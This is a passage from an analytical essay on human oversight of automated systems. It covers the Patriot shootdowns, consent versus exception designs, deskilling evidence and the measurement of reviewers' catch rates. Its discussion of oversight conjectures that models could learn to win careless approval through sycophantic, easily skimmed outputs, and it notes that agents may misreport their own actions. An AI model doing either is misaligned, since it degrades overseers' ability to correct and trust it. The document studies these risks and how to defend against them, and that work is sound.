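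The inquiry concluded that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier report for the Army, gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement. The two figures may cover different intervals, such as time from first detection and time from the missile warning. A crew with a minute might have radioed the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the symbol on the screen.

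After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires at whatever the system has classified as a threat. An interceptor launched and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

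US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Their agreement made all of them more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. On either account, the evidence for firing came from Patriot equipment. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

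Patriot also faced a severe version of the base-rate problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 9 engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 coalition flights. US Patriot units made two mistaken engagements, which is only about one for every 20,000 flights but 18% of their 11 engagements.

### Which failures were the crews' own

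The crews made some of the mistakes, but other people had made most of the decisions that led to them. The first crew accepted the missile classification and fired, perhaps with time to spare. The tactical director gave an order, not knowing or not remembering what the order would do in automatic mode.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | How it affected the crews |
|---|---|---|
| The software classed a wide range of flight paths as missiles | Designers | The warning on the screen was unreliable |
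| A battery lacked its communications equipment and one set of IFF codes | Planners and commanders | They had little to check the warning against |
| Automatic mode was close to all or nothing | Designers | They had few ways to influence an engagement short of halting it |
| Training stressed firing early and trusting the system | Trainers and commanders | They had little reason to use whatever time they had |
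| Inexperienced people held key posts | Personnel managers | They were less able to recognise an odd case |
| Returning a launcher to "ready" also released it to fire | Commanders who adopted the standby arrangement | They could not prepare without risking a launch |

The official investigations largely cleared the crews. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the first crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. Central Command also decided not to discipline anyone for the second shootdown. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight.

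In his 2007 report, Hawley puts "undisciplined automation" first in the chain of causes and defines it in almost the same words Parasuraman and Riley used for abuse. Prewar tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The Army assumed operators would compensate but never tested whether they could, and it left the known faults out of their training. This was automation abuse by the test set out earlier. The crews also relied too heavily on the system, which Hawley calls misuse, but years of instruction had encouraged them to do so.

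The general who commissioned Hawley's investigation had asked about the crews' "lack of vigilance". Hoffman and Hawley point out in *Myths of Automation Part 2* that asking the question this way already blames the operators. Hawley had a stake in the answer, having warned the Army eleven years before, but the British inquiry also listed the software criteria, firing doctrine and training among the contributory factors. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

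### What silence means under consent and exception

Patriot's two modes illustrate a choice that designers of automated systems face. A system can work by consent, acting only if a person agrees, or by exception, acting unless a person objects. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. An agent that shows an approval prompt before sending an email works by consent, while one that schedules the email for noon and lets the user cancel it works by exception.

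Consent and exception differ most when nobody responds. The person may have read the request and agreed with it, but may also be at lunch, busy with another agent or unaware of it. Under consent, the agent treats silence as a refusal, so an absent overseer causes delay. Under exception, it proceeds as if the person had agreed, and an absent overseer provides no protection.

A designer can choose between them by comparing the two costs. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and D the loss if a right action does not happen in time. When nobody answers, the agent should act only if

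p × H < (1 − p) × D

Suppose an agent wants to pay £5,000, there is a 1% chance that the payment is fraudulent, and paying late would cost £5. Paying now would lose £50 on average, and waiting would cost about £5, so the agent should not pay if the person doesn't reply. Now suppose an agent wants to block a bank card that it thinks a thief is using. There is a 30% chance that it is wrong, and blocking the card would then cause the customer £20 of inconvenience. If it is right, the thief would take £400 unless the card is blocked. Blocking the card costs £6 on average and waiting costs £280, so the agent should block it if the person doesn't reply. These estimates are rough, but the two costs often differ by enough that the choice is still clear. Comparing averages doesn't work where a single error could ruin the company.

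Some researchers doubt that consent is oversight at all. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between a person whose contribution the process needs before it can produce anything and a person outside the process who can correct it. Only the second counts as an overseer, because someone who routinely approves everything is just a step in the process. The paper is right about routine approval, as the Claude Code figures suggest. But someone who can correct the process provides no oversight either if they aren't paying attention, and the action then goes ahead. Requiring consent at least stops the action when nobody is there to approve it.

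Consent does not guarantee a good decision, however. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The crew had authority and correct information, but they had very little time and misread the information.

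The standby arrangement in Iraq was an improvised form of consent, and it failed because it had no separate command for "fire". An AI agent can have the same fault. For example, a user might pause an agent that has forty emails waiting to go out, then press "resume" to ask it a question, and all forty would be sent at once. The button should show what it will release, or the agent should be able to answer questions while its actions remain on hold.

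### Attacks that leave no time for consent

Armed forces can reply that consent is sometimes impossible. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who have to approve each interception may be overwhelmed. Even Hawley, despite his criticism, supports near-autonomous operation against such attacks. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. At least eight engagements succeeded, and none of the missiles did any damage.

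Taking authority away from the crews also created a risk. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

But the argument from speed applies to fewer cases than its supporters may suggest. A heavy attack could justify Patriot's automatic protocol, but the war in Iraq involved only nine missile engagements in a month. If the British figure of one minute is right, the first crew had time for at least one more check. Designers should measure how much time people have for each kind of decision, and use automatic firing only where people are too slow.

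Even where nobody can approve each shot, people can make some decisions beforehand. They can narrow the software's criteria to the missiles that the enemy actually has, as the British inquiry thought they should have. They can set safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended, and plan routes around the batteries. They can also reserve automatic mode for particular threats and periods, and give operators more chances to intervene. Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, described the system as having "man-in-the-loop" override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. But an override is of little use to an operator who has no reason to doubt what the screen shows.

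CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares two air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use similar automation very differently. How much control people keep depends partly on policy, so commanders can change it without waiting for new technology.

### Human judgment in military rules

US Defense Department policy leaves much of this to the judgement of the people who design, approve and use a weapon. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and established training and procedures. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that no international forum has agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the department bases its own mainly on the operator's role.

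The department recognises three levels of autonomy in weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first, semi-autonomous weapons, to a "human in the loop", which resembles consent. The second, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, is closest to a "human on the loop", which resembles exception. Weapons at the third level, called autonomous weapons, need no further operator action once activated.

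An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article also objects to the term "loop", because it implies continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons do not have. In its view, the judgement that matters comes when a person authorises force, before the weapon is deployed. This is sensible for a missile that nobody can recall, but the quality of that judgement depends on the information behind it. Patriot's commanders trusted the automatic mode even though tests had already revealed its faults.

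The word "appropriate" allows for different weapons and situations, but it also makes the requirement hard to enforce. Hawley describes an earlier requirement for "positive human control" of air defences that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users were confident that they met it even when they had little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the rule's 2023 text. The memorandum also requires annual reviews, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the department would limit them if the revision shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. According to DefenseScoop's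 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders will find it hard to assess any new wording.

A dispute over Israel's targeting in Gaza shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such reviews. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They said the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said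 analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check could hardly work, since confirming that a target is male cannot reveal that the system has picked the wrong man. If the military's account is accurate, the 20 seconds may have been only the last step of a longer examination. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and which sources they opened would help settle which account is accurate. A rule that only requires a person to approve each target would be satisfied under either account.

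### What the overseer of an AI agent needs

Most office decisions can wait far longer than a missile crew's can, so a company can usually give the person overseeing an agent better conditions for intervening. It should begin by deciding what the agent does with each kind of request when nobody answers.

| The agent wants to | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send a contract to a new customer | Wait, and ask a named colleague after four working hours | A late contract costs little, but a wrong one may bind the company |
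| Lock an account that a thief may be using | Lock it at once, and let staff unlock it | Delay helps the thief, and staff can reverse the lock |
| Delete records that look out of date | Move them to an archive for a year | Storage is cheap, and the agent may have misread the dates |
| Reply in public to a complaint | Keep a draft, and cancel it after a day | An old reply may no longer fit the facts |

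Asking a colleague helps only if the company has also decided what happens when the colleague does not answer.

#### Holding periods

A holding period is a delay between the agent's decision and its action, during which a person can object. It should be at least as long as the longest gap between checks of the queue, plus the time needed to decide. If a clerk checks the queue every four hours and needs 15 minutes for a case, the minimum is 4 hours 15 minutes, counted in working hours. If a company instead holds a payment for four hours by the clock, starting at 5:30 on a Friday evening, the clerk has no chance to stop it.

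A delay is most useful when new information is likely to arrive during it. A little more time would probably have let Patriot reclassify the Tornado. If a supplier's bank details change, the company can write to the supplier's old address and hold the first payment for three days to give the real supplier time to object, although some honest suppliers will then be paid late.

#### Undo

If the company can reverse an action, it may not need a holding period. But an undo works only while the old version exists, so the company has to keep that version for longer than it usually takes to discover a mistake. If the finance team compares its records every three months and backups are kept for 30 days, the team will find many errors after the backups have been deleted. Someone should also test the undo before relying on it. Some actions can't be undone, even when the software offers an undo. An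 email program that lets people "unsend" a message for ten seconds may simply be waiting ten seconds before sending it.

#### A stop control that carries no penalty

Under the FAA's design standard, automation should let users override it unless they have too little time to decide. Designers must also test automated systems under failure as well as in normal operation. For an agent, that means testing the stop control while the agent is busy, has other agents working for it and has jobs scheduled for the night.

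The stop control should cut off the agent's access to its tools, because the agent may not read a typed request to stop until it has finished a step. Stopping can also do harm, for example by leaving half the customers in a new database and half in the old one. Designers should therefore divide such work into stages that are safe to interrupt, and warn the user when the agent is between those stages.

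Operators also need to know that stopping the agent will not count against them. A company can discourage stops without threatening anyone if it measures staff by how much their agents produce, or if a stop destroys a morning's work. To avoid this, it can let anyone who sees a problem stop the agent without asking permission, save the agent's progress automatically, and avoid counting the lost time against that person's targets.

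Needless stops cost money, and a company can reasonably ask why someone stops an agent ten times a day. It should first check whether the display gives false alarms or hides what the agent is doing. If it criticises the person first, they will probably stop intervening even when they need to.

#### Records that the agent did not write

An agent's summary can be accurate and still leave out the most important fact, so the overseer should see the original material alongside the summary. For a change to a supplier's bank details, this could include the supplier's email with the sender's full address, the old and new details, and the bank's own confirmation. The tools the agent uses should log its actions, so that the overseer can see what happened even if the agent describes it wrongly. Designers should show the few items most likely to reveal an error and make the rest easy to open.

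Asking a second agent is a weaker check than it seems if both agents run on the same model and read the same documents, as with the two Patriot batteries. The clerk's phone call to the supplier avoids this problem. Independent material also matters because even experts tend to adopt an agent's view.

The FAA's standard adds that users should be able to check an automated system's setup and the information it receives, because many failures begin there. A screen showing which IFF codes the Patriot battery had loaded would have met part of this requirement. The standard also says that the system should keep users informed of its operating mode and warn them if they select one that may be unsafe. The tactical director needed such a warning before ordering the launchers to ready status. For an AI agent, the screen should show whether the agent asks before it acts or only reports afterwards, and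 which accounts it can use.

#### Evidence that an intervention worked

Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics. The tutors reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. They could read the conversations themselves, had a manageable workload and were mostly free to organise it. But the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, and the feedback changed the assistant only once as a result. The tutors found the task repetitive and doubted that their work made any difference.

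The researchers then made six changes to the interface. Tutors found the work more stimulating when they could filter conversations and choose which to focus on, and sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. But they still doubted whether they were having any effect. The study covered only eight tutors at one university, so it cannot show how common this is, and it examined what the work was like rather than how many errors the tutors caught. Still, the researchers' explanation is convincing, and improving the interface cannot make a person's corrections affect the system's behaviour if nothing connects the two.

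The tutors had time and independent information, but almost no power. They also reviewed conversations afterwards, so any correction would have come too late for the student who had received the wrong answer. A company that relies on this kind of review should decide who will repair the harm and who will change the agent. It should then tell the reviewer what was done about each, even if it decided to change nothing.

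## Keeping the skill that oversight depends on

A reviewer who has power, time and independent information must also know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Reviewers of an agent's output usually have this knowledge at first because they used to do the job themselves. But, as Bainbridge warned, people who stop doing a task lose the skill and their understanding of the current cases. When experienced staff leave, their replacements may never have done the task. Early automated plants had the same problem because they relied on former manual operators, whose successors would not have the same skills.

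These losses happen at different speeds. Someone can lose track of a case within an hour and catch up by reading the file, but a skill probably takes months or years to fade. A company that has stopped training beginners may not notice the loss until its last expert retires. Evidence of one loss is therefore weak evidence of another, and studies of automation often measure only one.

### Endoscopists who worked with and without AI

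During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. This measure makes colonoscopy a good setting for studying whether working with AI affects a skill.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres used it on some days and switched it off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before and after its arrival. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average. The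 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, on days without it. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the extra work alone could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

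The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five women in the group fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall when measured again, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge for the centres that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

On days when the AI was switched on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Randomised trials have generally found that these systems raise detection, by about eight points on average. Either the AI had weakened the doctors' skills so much that they did worse even with its help, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. The second explanation seems at least as likely, though the drop may itself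 be due to chance.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

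| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the inexperienced group did about as well at the end as at the start. The AI had helped them while it was on, but they apparently learned nothing from it.

The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds of detection up to 24% lower after AI than before, which would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case losing it would have made little difference.

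Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the effect may wear off after people stop using AI. But a person who has to take over from an agent does so while still using it regularly, with no time to regain the skill first. The Polish conditions are therefore more relevant to such takeovers, even though the Norwegian trial has the better design.

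Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady and those who were already good at it improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". However, three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

### The lumberjack effect and the nuclear crews

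Laboratory studies have mostly examined what happens when automation fails suddenly. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and compared that order with people's results using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if results always improve with more automation and −1 if they always get worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after people had to take over, and −0.29 for awareness of the situation. More automation thus tended to improve routine performance but worsen takeover and awareness, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In experiments that moved from automating analysis to automating the choice of action, the average for takeover was −0.90, though it covers at most six experiments.

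Only nine of the 18 experiments measured takeover, and most of the 18 used students as participants. Laboratory sessions are too short for people to lose a skill, so these results are evidence that people lose track of what is happening, but provide little evidence about deskilling. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that researchers have established such effects only for trained operators in bounded tasks, and that nobody yet knows whether they hold for generative AI.

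The effect may not hold for experts at work either. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Their measured awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. The result fitted doubts that Jamieson and Skraaning had formed over twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

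Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections to the experiment in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). The most serious is that the simulated failure was a plant valve that did not close, while the computerised system kept working and so may well have stayed helpful. The experimenters measured awareness by asking crews how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. With eight crews in each arrangement of the conditions, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. Finally, the crews' ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

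In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. The objection about the valve is hard to dismiss if the question is what happens when the automation itself goes wrong. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex settings, so they cannot assume that its results apply there.

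For AI agents, the answer may depend on what has gone wrong. The nuclear result gives some reason to hope that an invoice agent that is working normally will not make a clerk worse at dealing with a supplier's bankruptcy, but it gives no such reason if the problem is that the agent has misread the invoices. Licensed crews also practise regularly in simulators and follow written emergency procedures, which very few people who oversee agents do. If this protected the crews, their result supports training overseers properly rather than expecting an untrained clerk to do as well.

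### What programmers report

Evidence about programmers comes largely from their own accounts. In Anthropic's (2025) survey and interviews of its own staff, engineers described a "paradox of supervision", in which they need coding skills to supervise Claude but using Claude may erode those skills. One engineer worried "much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about losing skills for their own sake. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior might have and only someone with experience would recognise as a problem.

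Others were unconcerned. One engineer found that testing ideas faster had sped up learning. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to", which is roughly consistent with the Norwegian trial. Several compared the change with the move to higher-level programming languages, after which most programmers stopped managing computer memory by hand.

The survey does not show who is right, because it did not test anyone's skill. About half of the 132 respondents answered a general post, and the rest replied to direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. Their employer could identify all of them. The answers also date from August 2025, when engineers gave their agents much less to do.

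Some of the engineers used Claude to work in areas they had never learned, so they had no skill there to lose. One who normally worked on servers built a complex interface that they could not have built alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers relied too much on agents when coding in an unfamiliar language. A company that checks whether its reviewers are experienced should therefore also check which areas their experience covers.

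Beginners may have the same difficulty with everything they review. One senior engineer at Anthropic said that a junior engineer would need to make a deliberate effort to keep growing "rather than blindly accepting the model output". Another had noticed that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, though they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. If so, people who use the agent to learn may learn well from it, but the inexperienced Norwegian doctors are a reminder that doing better with help is not the same as learning.

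### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use agents get less practice in looking for evidence, doubting answers and working through problems. As their judgement weakens, they rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests, and so approve things they should have questioned.

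The paper adds that such approvals could make future agents harder to oversee. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. If they count a tired person's approval as a success, training may favour the outputs that tired people tend to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which give reviewers less reason to think. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as reviewers sometimes approve incorrect work and training rewards approval.

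| Step in the argument | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People who use agents do less of the work themselves | Good, from usage data and interviews |
| Their unaided skill declines | Disputed, with one observational study for it and one trial against |
| They approve with less care | Good for long runs of prompts, but fatigue could explain it without any loss of skill |
| Developers treat these approvals as signs of success | Plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility |
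| Models learn to win careless approval | Conjecture, by analogy with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
| Reviewers become still less careful, and the cycle repeats | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". Developers could break it at the fourth step by training only on approvals they have checked against the real outcome, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar. They also note that developers increasingly replace human feedback with feedback from AI, and regard this as a further loss of human correction. That may be so, but it would also reduce the damage that careless human approvals do in training.

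The slogan claims more than the evidence supports. Much of the research behind it is about people who used AI to do a task, not people who oversaw an agent. One experiment recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but a measurement taken during a task does not show a lasting decline. People seem to put their skill at risk when they stop doing the work themselves. Someone who oversees an agent on Monday and does the same job by hand on Tuesday may be at much less risk, and a company can schedule work this way.

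#### Will people adapt?

The paper rejects the objection that people will adjust to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a long plan already under way. This difference is real, and practice alone will not give anyone time to read more. The paper also cites people's own reports of declining attention, which are weaker evidence, and argues that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

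Rapid change gives some reason for less concern, however, since better agents make fewer mistakes for people to catch. People also adapt to working with agents. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, but they also switch off more of its prompts. Adaptation will probably make people more productive with agents, but it may not make them better at catching rare, serious errors, since they seldom see one to learn from.

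#### Will better tools suffice?

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept that better explanations and logs would help. They reply that assessing an explanation takes the very judgement that may be declining, that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can fix a shift that is too long. Their reply is convincing for tools that give the reviewer more to read.

The paper is less convincing about tools that do the checking. Anthropic's trial showed that an automatic check does not tire. The paper proposes automated checks only as a supplement to human review, but for some actions they could replace it, and a decline in the reviewer's skill would then matter much less.

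### What the remedies cost

The paper lists several ways to preserve skill, including regular work without the agent, rotation between tasks, and having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided work | Slower output during those hours | Mixed and indirect |
| Rotation | Training people for several jobs, and more handovers | Supports shorter sessions of monitoring; little on skill |
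| Judging first | Time on every case judged, and more people overruling a correct agent | Some, from experiments with other decision aids |

The cost of unaided work is easy to estimate. If an agent makes someone s times as productive, and that person spends a share u of working time without it, then

lost output = u × (1 − 1/s)

If a person works one day in ten without the agent, and the agent doubles their output, the company loses 10% × (1 − 1/2) = 5% of that person's output. Even if the agent multiplies output by ten, the loss is only 9%. If the company needs only two people who can take over, it loses this output only from those two.

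Some Anthropic engineers already do this by choice, and van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter responding to the Polish study, recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. But the Polish doctors already had plenty of unaided practice, doing 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without AI after it was introduced. Either that practice failed to stop AI from lowering their detection rate, or AI didn't cause the fall and the study is no evidence that they needed the practice. Scheduled practice may still work in longer blocks, or when people find out what they missed. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no sign of it, but a clerk can work through last month's invoices by hand and compare the results with what the company now knows.

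Rotating people between jobs helps with attention, since people miss more the longer they monitor. It preserves skill only if one of the jobs is doing the work itself. Moving a clerk from approving invoices to approving refunds gives no practice in processing either. Rotation can also weaken awareness, because each newcomer has to learn the state of the current cases. The plant operators Bainbridge describes came in early for this reason.

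A reviewer who judges before seeing the system's answer avoids anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, and also practises the task. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance in this way. Judging first also risks disuse, as with the students in the US Army experiments who answered first and then trusted themselves over a more accurate computer.

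A program could pick 15 of the 300 weekly invoices at random for the clerk to judge first. At four minutes each, these would take an hour a week, whereas if the clerk judged all 300 first, the agent would save almost no time. Random selection is probably the best place for most companies to start, because it takes little time and leaves a record of cases where the clerk and the agent disagreed. Longer blocks of unaided work are worth the extra time for the few people who would have to run the process if the agent failed. New staff also need such a block before they start reviewing, because they have not yet learned the skill that the random checks maintain.

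Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that looked only at its combined rate could miss a decline in unaided performance while the AI made up for it.

### When to stop relying on human takeover

Van de Sande and colleagues compare the way doctors' skills may shift under AI with what happened with calculators and autopilots, but those two cases are very different. When a calculator breaks, an accountant picks up another one, so firms don't need their accountants to keep practising long division. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot has to fly the aircraft, so airlines pay for pilots to keep practising. A company should decide which of the two its agent resembles. Problems arise when its safety plan relies on people to take over from the agent but its training budget doesn't pay for them to stay in practice.

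Sometimes people could not realistically take over from an agent, however much they practiced. Suppose the invoice agent works so well that the company grows from 300 invoices a week to 3,000 and keeps the same clerk. The clerk may still match invoices perfectly, but could handle only a tenth of them by hand. In other cases, a failure does harm before anyone can work out what the agent was doing, or the last people who knew the job have left and a replacement would need a year to learn it. A company may also decide not to pay for practice, which is legitimate as long as it stops relying on the skill.

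It then needs another plan for the day the agent fails. The invoice company could keep a list of the suppliers who would stop deliveries if they were not paid, have the clerk pay those by hand, and let the rest wait. It could also keep a second system ready, built on a different model, or pay an outside accounting firm to stay available. If none of these would prevent a loss the company cannot accept, it should give the agent less of the work.

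A company that no longer expects its clerk to take over from the agent can still keep other forms of oversight. The clerk can halt payments or decide which supplier matters most without being able to match 3,000 invoices. But if the clerk can no longer tell a good match from a bad one, the company has lost expert review as well as its manual fallback, and it should remove both from the documents it shows its auditors and insurers.

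## Testing whether oversight works before relying on it

Before a company tells its auditors that people check its agents' work, it should find out how many of the agents' mistakes those people catch. Most companies already know their approval rate, the share of an agent's requests that reviewers accept, but this doesn't measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. A high rate, such as Claude Code's 97%, can result from either a good agent or an inattentive reviewer.

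Suppose two companies each have a person review 1,000 requests, and neither reviewer ever rejects a correct one.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests | 10 | 90 |
| Faulty requests the reviewer stops | 9 | 9 |
| Approval rate | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Faulty requests that go ahead | 1 | 81 |

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. If it rises from 95% to 99% over six months, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

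### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two other figures describe the reviewer rather than the agent:

catch rate = faulty requests stopped / all faulty requests

false-alarm rate = correct requests stopped / all correct requests

Company A's reviewer catches 90% of faults and Company B's catches 10%. A company also needs to know the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. For example, if 10 of 1,000 refund claims are false, a clerk who rejects all 1,000 catches every false claim but also rejects 990 valid ones.

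| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | False claims stopped | Honest claims stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk | 80% | 2% | 8 of 10 | about 20 of 990 |
| Second clerk | 90% | 20% | 9 of 10 | 198 of 990 |

The second clerk stops one more false claim than the first, but also 178 more honest ones. If a colleague needs ten minutes to recheck each stopped claim, catching that one extra false claim takes about 30 more hours. Few shops would spend that much staff time to save £300, though an airport might spend it to find one more bomb.

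Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The first clerk scores about 2.9 and the second about 2.1. The second clerk is worse at telling false claims from honest ones, and catches more of the false ones only by saying "no" more often. Telling staff to be more careful may also just make them say "no" more often.

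Nobody can directly calculate a reviewer's catch rate in real work, because mistakes that everyone missed are not counted. The usual solution is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have tested for decades whether security officers notice threats in baggage. Officers who watch X-ray images of bags almost never see a bomb, so it is hard to tell from their ordinary work whether they would notice one. Many airports measure this with threat image projection, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. A message reveals the test once the officer has responded or taken too long.

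One early American trial especially resembles the oversight of an AI agent. Maguire and Dunn wrote a test plan for using projected threats with the CTX 5000, a scanner that automatically detects possible explosives in checked baggage. Its operators had to separate real threats from the harmless bags that set it off. The plan listed the questions in advance, including whether the method improved and maintained operators' detection of homemade bombs.

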